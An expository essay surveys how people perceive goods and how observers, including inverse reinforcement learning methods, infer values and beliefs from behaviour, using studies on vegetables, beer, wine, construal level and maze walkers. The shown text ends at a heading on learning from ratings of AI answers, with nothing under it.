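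Defenders of the principle can describe the zero outcomes differently. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 gave up a certain 100 million, so she gets "nothing, with regret". Someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway, so she gets "nothing, without regret". The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Baccelli and Mongin object that the relabelling leaves out a regret. If she regrets missing 100 million, she should also regret choosing A when one of balls 1–10 is drawn, because B would have paid 500 million. A standard theory measures regret as the gap between what she got and the best she could have got from the same ball. On that measure, the choice between A and B involves exactly the same regrets as the choice between C and D, so regret can't explain why she switches. Disappointment is a better explanation,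 because it compares a prize with the lottery's average. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing in B. But a theory of disappointment that reproduces Allais's choices violates the sure-thing principle.

Redescribing outcomes therefore protects the axioms less than the Herb example suggests. An observer can make any choices fit the axioms if he attaches feelings only where he needs them. If he has to say how regret works and apply it to every outcome, the choices may still violate the axiom. Schwarz, discussing their paper, would keep the expected utility formula and constrain the utility function, though he grants that defining utility over material goods and revising the formula may be more convenient for some purposes.

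### Listing only what people can trade

Filipović thinks that no rule for splitting outcomes will work. If the agent's interests decide what counts as an outcome, nearly everything is permitted, and if an outside standard decides, rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency. He would rather not split outcomes at all, and would list only things that a person can choose or exchange whatever else is on offer, such as home, Rome and mountaineering. An object's history can still count, since $100 that a person stole differs from $100 that he was given. So the widow's ring and its copy would still be two goods, but Maurice's home would be one good whatever the alternative.

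Maurice's preferences then form a cycle again, and Filipović accepts that this can be rational. The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader can exploit them. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays $1 to exchange it for a ticket to Rome, and another $1 to give up Rome and stay at home. When the trader offers him the mountains again, staying at home has become cowardly, so he pays a third dollar to get his original ticket back. The four-outcome list doesn't prevent this loss, because the trader is exchanging tickets rather than the outcomes on the list.

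Broome regards this as sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer turned Maurice's harmless evening at home into a cowardly one. Filipović answers that the trader used no information that Maurice lacked. He also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited them in this way. Maurice could protect himself by accepting the first holiday that is good enough and then refusing to trade.

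This list is the easiest for the tour operator to write. It is checkable, common and fixed, and he can print it before Maurice arrives. But he can't assign utilities to the three holidays, because Maurice's preferences among them form a cycle and no set of numbers can represent that. He would have to predict Maurice's choice some other way. If Maurice does take the first acceptable holiday, his choice depends on which one the operator mentions first.

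## Evidence on how differently people see the same object

The widow and Maurice are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often real people see things so differently. If most shoppers see most products roughly as a laboratory measures them, economists can describe ordinary goods by their measured characteristics and treat wedding rings as exceptions. Otherwise, they will have trouble describing even ordinary goods, such as a bag of vegetables.

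### What Dutch shoppers believed about vegetables

Lancaster assumed that every consumer sees the same consumption technology, and Wierenga tested this assumption with vegetables. In May 1978 a market research agency interviewed 300 Dutch housewives about 15 common vegetables. The women sorted the vegetables into groups, said which of each pair they preferred, and rated each one from 1 to 5 for iron, vitamin A, vitamin C, carbohydrates and protein. They also marked which vegetables fitted each of eleven phrases, such as "real vegetable" and "for those doing heavy work". Then they chose a week's vegetables for a family of four from a price list, one day at a time, with an imaginary 15 guilders. Wierenga developed his model on data from 150 of the women and tested it on the other 150.

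The women rated vitamin C the most important nutrient, at an average of 4.43 out of 5. But Wierenga found practically no correlation (0.02) between their average ratings of how much vitamin C each vegetable contained and the amounts in the official food tables. Their ratings for iron (0.82) and vitamin A (0.83) matched the tables much better.

Shoppers who thought a vegetable was rich in vitamin C usually thought it was rich in iron too, and the two sets of ratings correlated at +0.80. The true contents correlate at −0.29, so vegetables with more of one tend to have slightly less of the other. Wierenga's explanation is that shoppers can't remember a separate figure for every nutrient, so they remember only whether a vegetable is good for you. This is a difference in belief, which a copy of the food tables could correct.

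The women also differed from one another. Wierenga measured their agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 0 if people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.42 for iron, 0.23 for vitamin C and only 0.13 for carbohydrates. This means that two women picked at random would have rankings of the vegetables that correlate at about 0.4 for iron and 0.1 for carbohydrates. Agreement was higher than chance would produce for all three nutrients, but the women were far from seeing the vegetables the same way.

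The women agreed more about what sort of thing each vegetable was. When they decided which of the 15 vegetables were "real" vegetables, two women gave the same answer for 11.4 of them on average, compared with 7.7 if they had answered at random. Wierenga applied five statistical methods to the ratings and groupings, and each produced essentially the same three dimensions, which he called distinction (asparagus is expensive and festive), energy (cabbage is filling) and micro-components (vitamins and iron). He also divided the women by age, social class, education, employment and how urban their neighbourhood was, and found no group that used other dimensions.

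This is the study's best evidence for an objective specification. The three dimensions don't match the chemistry well, but the whole sample shared them. An economist could also check them by asking shoppers other than the one whose choices he wants to explain, much as Ladd's ice cream researchers asked a panel of tasters. However, two people can both judge vegetables by how healthy they are and still disagree about whether leeks are healthy. The averages in Wierenga's table don't show that kind of disagreement.

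### What they preferred and what they bought

Wierenga used each woman's choices between pairs of vegetables to estimate how much weight she gave to each dimension. He also included whether she said she liked the taste. He then repeated the estimate with measured iron, vitamin A and protein in place of the three perceived dimensions. The table gives the average correlation between a woman's actual ranking of the vegetables and the ranking from her estimated utility function.

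| | Perceived characteristics | Measured nutrients |
|---|---|---|
| More of a characteristic always changes utility in the same direction | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| A characteristic can have an ideal amount | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The women's perceptions of the vegetables therefore explained their preferences only slightly better than the vegetables' chemical composition did. The women also varied widely in how much weight they gave each characteristic. For example, 64% seemed to think a vegetable could supply too much energy, while only 14% seemed to think so about vitamins and iron. So they differed in their tastes, as Lancaster expected, but also in what they thought the vegetables contained.

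The estimated utility functions were much worse at predicting the week's shopping. According to her own utility function, the average woman should have preferred about 51 of the other 149 women's baskets to the one she chose, compared with about 75 by chance. The standard model also predicted that each woman would buy one or two different vegetables, but they bought eight or nine on average. The correlation between its predicted quantities and the actual ones was at most 0.35.

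Wierenga raised the correlation to 0.42 by adding a desire for variety, which received three-quarters of the weight. Measured nutrients did about as well as perceived ones here, with a lower correlation (0.36) but a slightly smaller average error. The best model with perceived characteristics still reached 0.40 for the women he had held back for testing, although the perceptions it used came entirely from other people.

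A reviewer then suggested a cruder rule, which assumes that a woman spends the same amount on every vegetable whose taste she likes. It ignores both actual and perceived vitamin content, yet it beat every version of the model, with a correlation of 0.45 and an average error about a quarter smaller. This is a poor result for Lancaster's theory, but it doesn't support a richer account of how people see vegetables either. Wierenga suggests that he may have measured the characteristics badly, or that shoppers don't worry about the vitamins in one day's vegetables because they can make up for them during the rest of the week. In that case, characteristics should matter more when people buy a single expensive thing, such as a car.

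Of the 150 women, 114 bought cucumbers. The theory predicts that few would, because several other vegetables provided more distinction, energy and vitamins for the same money. Wierenga points out that cucumber serves a different purpose, since Dutch cooks use it to garnish a dish and almost never as the main vegetable. Only 20 baskets contained asparagus, although no other vegetable beat it on all three dimensions.

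### Bitterness that only some people can taste

The rule that predicted best relied on each woman's report of which vegetables tasted good. Two women's reports on cabbage may differ because they like the same flavour to different degrees, or because the cabbage tastes more bitter to one of them.

Inherited differences in taste show that the second explanation is sometimes correct. In 1931 the American chemist Arthur Fox let powdered phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) drift into the air of his laboratory. A colleague complained of the bitter taste, but Fox tasted nothing. In 2003 the geneticist Un-kyung Kim and colleagues found that common variants of a single taste receptor gene accounted for 55 to 85 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity to PTC. Cabbage and cauliflower, both on Wierenga's list, contain related bitter compounds.

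In this case, an observer can detect a difference in experience from a saliva sample, without asking people how things taste. He could also describe it in the same terms for everyone, by listing "this compound, eaten by someone with the sensitive variant" and "this compound, eaten by someone without it" as separate goods. He can't learn from the gene whether the person minds the bitterness, since plenty of people enjoy bitter coffee. He has this test only because geneticists found a receptor that responds to particular chemicals. Nobody has a comparable test for why holding a ring comforts a widow and saddens her sister-in-law.

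### Beer with vinegar in it

People with the same taste receptors may experience the same drink differently if they believe different things about it. In *Try It, You'll Like It*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) asked drinkers in two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar added. Nearly 400 people took part in three experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*. In each experiment, one group never heard about the vinegar, another heard about it before tasting, and a third heard about it after tasting but before giving their verdict.

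In a separate sample, 80% of people expected the plain beer to taste better than the one with vinegar. Yet about 60% of those who tasted the beers without knowing about the vinegar preferred the one that contained it. Learning about the vinegar significantly reduced people's preference for that beer only when they were told before tasting. This suggests that knowing about the vinegar changed the taste itself, because people who simply counted vinegar against a beer should have done so whenever they found out.

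This complicates the idea that differences in belief disappear as people learn the facts. The drinkers who heard about the vinegar first had a more accurate belief about the beer but enjoyed it less, and neither group's experience is obviously correct. One reader of the Association's summary objected that balsamic vinegar is mostly cooked grape juice, so the word "vinegar" may have misled people. If so, a true description gave the drinkers a false belief, which then affected how the beer tasted to them.

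Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, doubted that the experiment had isolated the effect of telling drinkers about the vinegar. A name like "MIT brew" might have made uninformed drinkers expect something special, especially beside a Budweiser. People expecting vinegar might also have gulped the beer to avoid tasting it, and so paid less attention to the flavour rather than experiencing it differently.

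Williams ran his own version at a free lemonade stand on a cycle path in Somerville, Massachusetts. His 75 participants compared ordinary lemonade with a slightly watered-down batch, and he called both "samples of lemonade". Among those who weren't told about the water, 50% preferred the diluted lemonade, compared with 54% of those told before tasting and 60% of those told afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the beer result, because groups of about 25 can reveal only very large effects and people exercising on the path may have welcomed the extra water. The men's choices did resemble the beer drinkers', but only five men were told afterwards.

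Prices can have a similar effect. Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, scanned people's brains while they tasted what they wrongly believed were different wines sold at different prices. Raising the stated price of a wine made people rate its flavour more highly and increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that many neuroscientists associate with pleasant experiences. Baba Shiv, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2008) that price was changing people's experiences with a product.

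Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) summarised the result as a $90 bottle tasting better than a $10 bottle of the same wine, and asked why the researchers didn't simply ask people which they liked. A taster may praise the expensive wine to avoid looking ignorant, and brain activity is harder to fake than a rating. But the scans help with this problem only if activity in that region tracks pleasure.

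Hiding the label can make very different products seem alike. *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) mentions a 2010 study in which people couldn't tell dog food from pâté in a blind test. An economist can include the label and price in the description of a product. This description is as checkable as a chemical one, since anyone can read a label. But people may react differently to the same label. Williams cites a 1978 experiment in which men enjoyed identical cigarettes more under a masculine brand name, and women under a feminine one.

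People's experience of an object sometimes changes even when the object, its label and the facts about it stay the same. In *The vicarious construal effect*, Jung, Gonzalez and Critcher (2020) report eleven studies in which people considered how somebody else would see something. People got used to it more slowly when they thought about a newcomer's reaction, and thinking about how fans or non-fans would see a performance changed how they experienced it themselves. The participants didn't notice the cause and believed they were learning about the thing itself or about their own preferences. People who are asked why their ratings changed may therefore give a sincere but mistaken answer.

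### A different object or a different judgment

In 1940 the psychologist Solomon Asch distinguished "a change in the object of judgment" from a change in how someone judges the same object, as Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010) recount in *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*. Suppose a woman gives politicians a low rating on Monday and a high one on Friday. She may have come to think better of the same politicians, which is a change in v in the notation U(x) = v(c(x)). Or she may have had a politician she despises in mind on Monday and one she admires on Friday, which is a change in c. Her ratings are the same in either case, so an observer can't tell from them alone whether c or v changed.

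According to Ledgerwood and her co-authors, psychologists proposed one remedy in 1974, which was to specify the object the same way every time they asked about it. Asking about "your senator" would produce steadier answers than asking about "politicians". But this works only if people answer the question as the researcher specified it, and surveys about the environment suggest that they often don't.

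Economists use contingent-valuation surveys to put a price on things that nobody sells. They describe a good and ask people what they would pay for it. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked about covering oil ponds with nets so that migratory birds wouldn't drown in them. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

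These people were probably valuing something that was the same in all three versions, rather than the birds. If they were valuing birds, the first 2,000 were worth 4 cents each to the average respondent, and the next 198,000 were worth less than a hundredth of a cent each. David Schkade and John Payne asked people to think aloud while answering a similar survey. Some compared the payment to a charitable donation, and others wanted to show that they cared about the environment in general. The number of birds was checkable, common and fixed, but it wasn't what these people were paying for. This is closer to a difference in purpose than in taste, because they were using the question to do something other than buy birds.

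Defenders of these surveys reasonably reply that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, ranging from much less than 1% to about 2%. Respondents who focused on the percentages would have seen three small losses and might sensibly have offered similar amounts. On this reading, they did value the good in the survey, but the survey described it accurately in two ways, and the economists expected people to use the number of birds rather than the percentage.

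### Near and distant events

Construal-level theory is the best-known attempt to predict how people will see something from facts an observer can check. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, are less likely to happen, or concern people unlike themselves. A guest thinks of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but the day before it she thinks about what to wear. Ledgerwood and her co-authors argue that this is useful, because plans for the distant future should depend on features that will still be there when it arrives. If they are right, the same wedding becomes a different good as it approaches, but an observer who knows the date can roughly predict how it changes.

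The original evidence came from small experiments. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those imagining next year chose the abstract description more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations when 68 students in New York imagined a new apartment either 3 miles or 3,000 miles away.

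*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments and adapted them to the other two kinds of distance. Its 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. A positive number in the table means people were more abstract about distant things, as the theory predicts.

| What the researchers varied | Original effect | New effect |
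|---|---|---|
| Time: tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place: a nearby city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Person: someone like or unlike the participant | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood: a 95% or 5% chance | No direct original | 0.03 |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and the effect was tiny. On a list of 19 activities, people imagining next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions, while people imagining tomorrow chose 9.1. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person imagining next year would choose more abstract descriptions about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% implied by the original result.

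The reversed result for people probably reflects a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and participants seem to have chosen nicer descriptions for people like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect disappeared. They also calculate that an experiment would need almost 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for time, while the median earlier experiment had 70.

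Defenders of the theory blame the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment that find an effect of time. But inattention can't explain much of the gap, because leaving out the participants who failed a check on whether they understood the instructions, about 17% of the total, didn't change the estimate of 0.08 for time.

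Other recent tests of construal level theory are mostly discouraging. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when rerun on a total of 6,513 people. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, had more success with a task in which people sort words by pressing keys. People tend to respond faster in such tasks when the words that share a key seem to belong together, and the results linked words about the future with abstract nouns. But the link was largely absent for words about the past, although the past is also distant.

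Time may still have a small effect, at least for the future. That effect would be of little use to an observer, because people in the same group differed from one another far more than the two groups did. Guests may well see a wedding differently as it gets closer, but an observer couldn't work out how a particular guest sees it from the date alone.

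## Inferring values from behaviour

An observer can learn little from a wedding's date about how a particular guest sees the wedding, but he could also watch what she does. He would then have to infer both what she values and how she sees her options, and a single choice usually fits many combinations of the two.

Suppose Carol chooses food 2 (1 unit of protein and 3 of vitamin C) over food 1 (2 units of protein and 1 of vitamin C) at the same price. She may have Ben's tastes and weight protein and vitamin C equally, so she values food 2 at 4 and food 1 at 3. Or she may have Ann's tastes and weight protein three times as much as vitamin C, but mistakenly think food 1 has only 1 unit of protein. She would then value food 2 at 6 and food 1 at 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. In the notation U(x) = v(c(x)), her choice is due to v in the first case and to a mistake in c in the second.

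### Telling people the facts

As with Ann and Ben, the laboratory's figures would show which of the two explanations is correct. Carol will switch to food 1 only if she was wrong about the protein, because correcting that mistake raises the food's value to her from 4 to 7.

This information test works only if Carol believes the figures and they change only her belief. The beer drinkers who heard about the vinegar before tasting seem to have had a different experience as well as a more accurate belief. The observer must also guess which fact she has wrong. If he tells her only about the vitamin C, she will keep buying food 2 whichever explanation is correct.

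The test is still useful when a person isn't mistaken. Suppose the insurer shows the widow an assay proving that the copy has the same weight and purity as her ring, and she still refuses the copy. The insurer can now rule out a mistake about the gold, but he hasn't learned what she sees in her ring.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Carol's two explanations both assume that she is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They call whatever connects a person's values to her behaviour a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns behaviour π:

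p(R) = π

The planner contains everything about the person except her values, so it includes her biases and false beliefs. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Carol might care only about chocolate and have a planner that sends her to food 2 regardless.

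Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, Carol wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does. Each takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

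The ranking depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are longer. Their argument about opposite values is stronger. If we reverse the sign of all Carol's values and assume that she always aims for the worst result by the reversed values, her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few characters.

The information test can't rule out this reversed Carol. Her weights are −3 and −1, and she always takes the food she likes least. While she misjudges the protein, she values food 1 at −4 and food 2 at −6, so she takes food 2. After seeing the laboratory's figures, she values food 1 at −7 and switches to it, as the ordinary Carol would. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

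Yet people judge each other's wants and beliefs all the time. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. Onlookers infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Hayek's analogy with our own minds is one source of such assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people don't usually seek out what they dislike, is enough to dismiss the reversed Carol. But a machine can't learn that assumption from behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply it.

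### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for cleaning a table is hard to write. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore proposed *inverse* reinforcement learning in 2000, in which the machine infers a reward function from what people do.

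Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

The method starts with a list of states the person can be in and actions she can take. A transition function T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The observer tries a reward function R, calculates how someone with those values would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts R until the two match. Since people are inconsistent, most versions let them choose better actions more often rather than always:

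P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. The sum covers every action b she could take, and σ measures how erratic her choices are.

Observing more choices doesn't necessarily reveal how Carol sees the foods. If she weights the characteristics equally and σ = 1, she will pick food 2 on 73% of her shopping trips. If she cares more about protein but misjudges food 1, she will pick food 2 on 88% of trips with σ = 1, but on 73% with σ = 2. So even after a thousand trips, the observer could attribute the same record either to different values or to a mistake combined with more random choices.

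By Rawat and Rust's formula, a model with ten states and three actions has 321 unknown quantities, 300 of which are the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Her behaviour provides only 20 independent frequencies. Economists usually remove the 300 by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match how the world works. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the observer likewise assumes that the person plans with the true T. In the notation used for Carol, he assumes that her c is accurate and attributes everything else to v.

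An observer who already knows what people want can also use their behaviour to infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred from the direction of their serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances.

Even when a person's beliefs are accurate, several reward functions may fit her behaviour. A commuter who walks home over a bridge every evening may want to get home quickly, or she may enjoy the bridge. If the city opens a quicker tunnel, she will switch to it if she wants speed but not if she prefers the bridge. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that she plans well and understands both environments. If she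 hasn't heard about the tunnel, she will keep crossing the bridge even if she only wants to get home quickly, and an observer will wrongly infer that she enjoys it.

How much such errors matter depends on why the observer wants the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the wrong reward function can be good enough for a machine built to copy someone, if it still copies her well, but not for a machine meant to find out what she wants. They think no model of human behaviour will ever be fully accurate, so they study whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred values. They cite a 2021 experimental study in which inaccurate models led to large errors in the inferred values, which shrank as the models improved.

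### Passages that people don't notice

Some researchers have tried to infer people's beliefs along with their values. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for simulated agents that had false beliefs and were prone to temptation. Their program explained the agents' choices much as human judges did, but a few actions often weren't enough to identify one set of preferences.

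Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to construals in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a local bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she goes to the restaurant because she doesn't realise the building is unlocked. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues warn against the same mistake in public policy, where officials might think people don't want a benefit when they have never heard of it.

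Write ζ for the path a person takes. The standard observer assumes that she plans with the true T, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reward function is:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

Rane and colleagues' observer also considers that she may be planning with a simplified version of the world, T̃, in which the building is just an obstacle. He calculates the probability of each combination of reward function and construal:

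P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

They compared the two methods on mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stand in the way, but some have a lighter blue notch that people can walk through. Some simulated walkers know this and others treat every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but doesn't notice notches. Only the first of three mazes has a route to pink that doesn't go through a notch, so she goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

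A simplified calculation shows why the methods disagree. Assume all four kinds of walker are equally common, and a walker who sees a way to both goals picks the one she likes less 5% of the time.

| Kind of walker | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.9500 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451 |
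| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice them | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.0500 |

The standard observer compares only the two walkers who notice notches, and is 95% sure that she prefers yellow. The joint observer compares all four, and is 91% sure that she prefers pink. He relies heavily on the first maze, where she could reach both goals whether or not she noticed notches. From the other two mazes alone, he would put the probability of pink at about 35%.

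Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. In the hard case, the reward-only model assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walker understood notches, the two models performed about equally well.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case 70 were right, and in each of the other three 98 or 99 were. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the reward-only model's. Four cases are too few to make much of the difference between those correlations, but 70 correct answers is far more than guessing would produce.

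However, the participants had a lot of help. They knew from the instructions that walkers always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. So they started with the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think every observer needs, and they knew which construals were possible. Yet 30 of them still misjudged the hard case. Someone watching Alice in a real city would have to think of the unlocked door himself.

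### How large the error can be

To estimate what an observer risks by ignoring construals, Rane and colleagues use a formula from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It compares the plan an observer would learn if he modelled the person's construal with the plan he would learn if he didn't. When he carries them out in the real world, the difference in total reward is at most

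γ × Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward or penalty available in one step. The mismatch is the total absolute difference between T and T̃ across all possible results of the action the person is most wrong about. For example, someone who thinks a move works 95% of the time when it works 90% is off by 0.05 for success and 0.05 for failure, a mismatch of 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, the formula gives 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. This is large because the best possible total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the worst is −10.

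But 9 is only an upper bound. The loss could be zero, for example if the person is wrong about a move that nobody would want to make. Both papers call the bound tight, which would mean that the loss can get that large, but the example Viano and colleagues give falls well short of it. In their example, an expert heads for a good place worth 1 per step, but 5% of the time she slips into a bad place worth −1 per step and can't leave. The learner never slips, but it copies how often she ends up in each place, so it goes to the bad place on purpose one time in twenty. The good place is worth 9 in total and the bad one −9, so the loss is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, a tenth of the bound. The example does show that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

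The formula's bound is too loose to be useful for the mazes. A walker who mistakes a notch for a wall thinks a move that always works will always fail, which is a mismatch of 2. With the same γ and Rₘₐₓ, the bound is then 180, although no two plans can differ by more than 20. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the formula that ignoring construals causes serious errors.

### Inferring what drivers ignore

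Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took the approach from mazes to roads. Like Rane and colleagues, they build on value-guided construal, a theory that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2022. According to this theory, people leave details out of their picture of a task when including them would take more effort than it is worth. Banerjee and colleagues treat a construal C as the set of objects a driver attends to, and score it as follows:

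value of C = value of the resulting plan in the real world − number of objects in C

For example, a driver overtaking a slow car should also watch for a car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked by the road. Suppose that watching only the slow car leads to a plan worth 40, because he may crash. Watching the passing lane too raises this to 100, and watching the parked car as well adds nothing. After subtracting 1 for each car watched, the three construals score 39, 98 and 97, so he will usually watch only the two moving cars.

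Drivers also have habits of attention. Someone used to winters in North Dakota may look out for ice that a Californian would miss. Banerjee and colleagues add a weight for each habit to the score, and the observer looks for the weights that make the driver's behaviour most probable.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world, with 125 trips each. The method recovered the drivers' habits well for ice and traffic cones, but less well for parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone, but hitting a parked car lost them 100 and ended the trip, so they had reason to watch for parked cars whatever their habits. An observer may therefore learn least about people's attention where mistakes have the worst consequences.

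They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver's tendency to overlook ice as a liking for driving on it. This explanation fitted badly even after they adjusted how much he liked ice between cones, how erratic he was and how much he discounted the future. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the imitation mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, and sometimes never reached its destination.

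This is a more hopeful result than Carol's case, because the driver's behaviour counted against a difference in values without anybody telling him about the ice. But the result depends on which values the observer considers. Rawat and Rust note that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state always reproduces those frequencies exactly. Banerjee and colleagues got a clear answer partly because they allowed only a few simple ways of liking ice.

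The last experiment used ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each of 215 simulated drivers attended to one other vehicle at a time, and 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover a driver's habits reliably. The final estimate took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The method is therefore practical, but we don't yet know whether it works on people. The simulated drivers followed the same model that the observer used to interpret them, and the observer already knew what they wanted. Each driver also kept one construal for a whole trip, while a real driver who has overlooked the ice will notice it when the car skids. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that future work study human drivers, allow construals to change, and infer rewards and attention together.

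Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a method that recovered the same reward function from two simulated people who had the same goals but different beliefs. The observer must know that they judge an unfinished path by adding the reward so far to the reward they expect to follow. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose behaviour changes as they learn. Many earlier methods ruled this out by assuming that a person always acts the same way in the same situation. An observer who pooled Carol's purchases from before and after she saw the laboratory's figures would wrongly make that assumption.

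### Goals the observer has already listed

In Rane and colleagues' mazes, the walkers disagree about which routes are open, but everyone agrees that the goals are a pink square and a yellow square. The walkers' construals replace T, which describes what leads to what, while R still assigns rewards to states the observer has listed. Banerjee and colleagues' construals can only leave objects out, so the driver never sees anything on the road that the observer doesn't.

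The widow sees more in her ring than the insurer does. Suppose his list has one entry for "a four-gram 18-carat ring", and he watches her sell the copy for $500 and refuse $500 for her own. To him, she has both sold and refused to sell the same thing at the same price. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would lead him to conclude that she is indifferent between the ring and $500 and chooses at random. A value of $500 is far too low for her own ring, which she values at $5,000, and too high for the copy if she would have taken $400. A simplified T̃ wouldn't help him, because she isn't wrong about what happens when she sells a ring.

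Researchers can sometimes add what a model is missing. In an ordinary model, two friends share their dishes because each wants to taste several. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* adds their relationship to the model, so an observer can also infer from the sharing how close they are. The insurer could likewise list "the ring from her wedding" separately and learn from two or three offers how much more she values it, but he would have to think of that entry first. Rane and colleagues wrote the possible construals into their model by hand, and they accept that this wouldn't work outside the laboratory, where people might notice or ignore countless features. The insurer would probably do better to ask the widow why she refused.

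## Learning from people's ratings of AI answers

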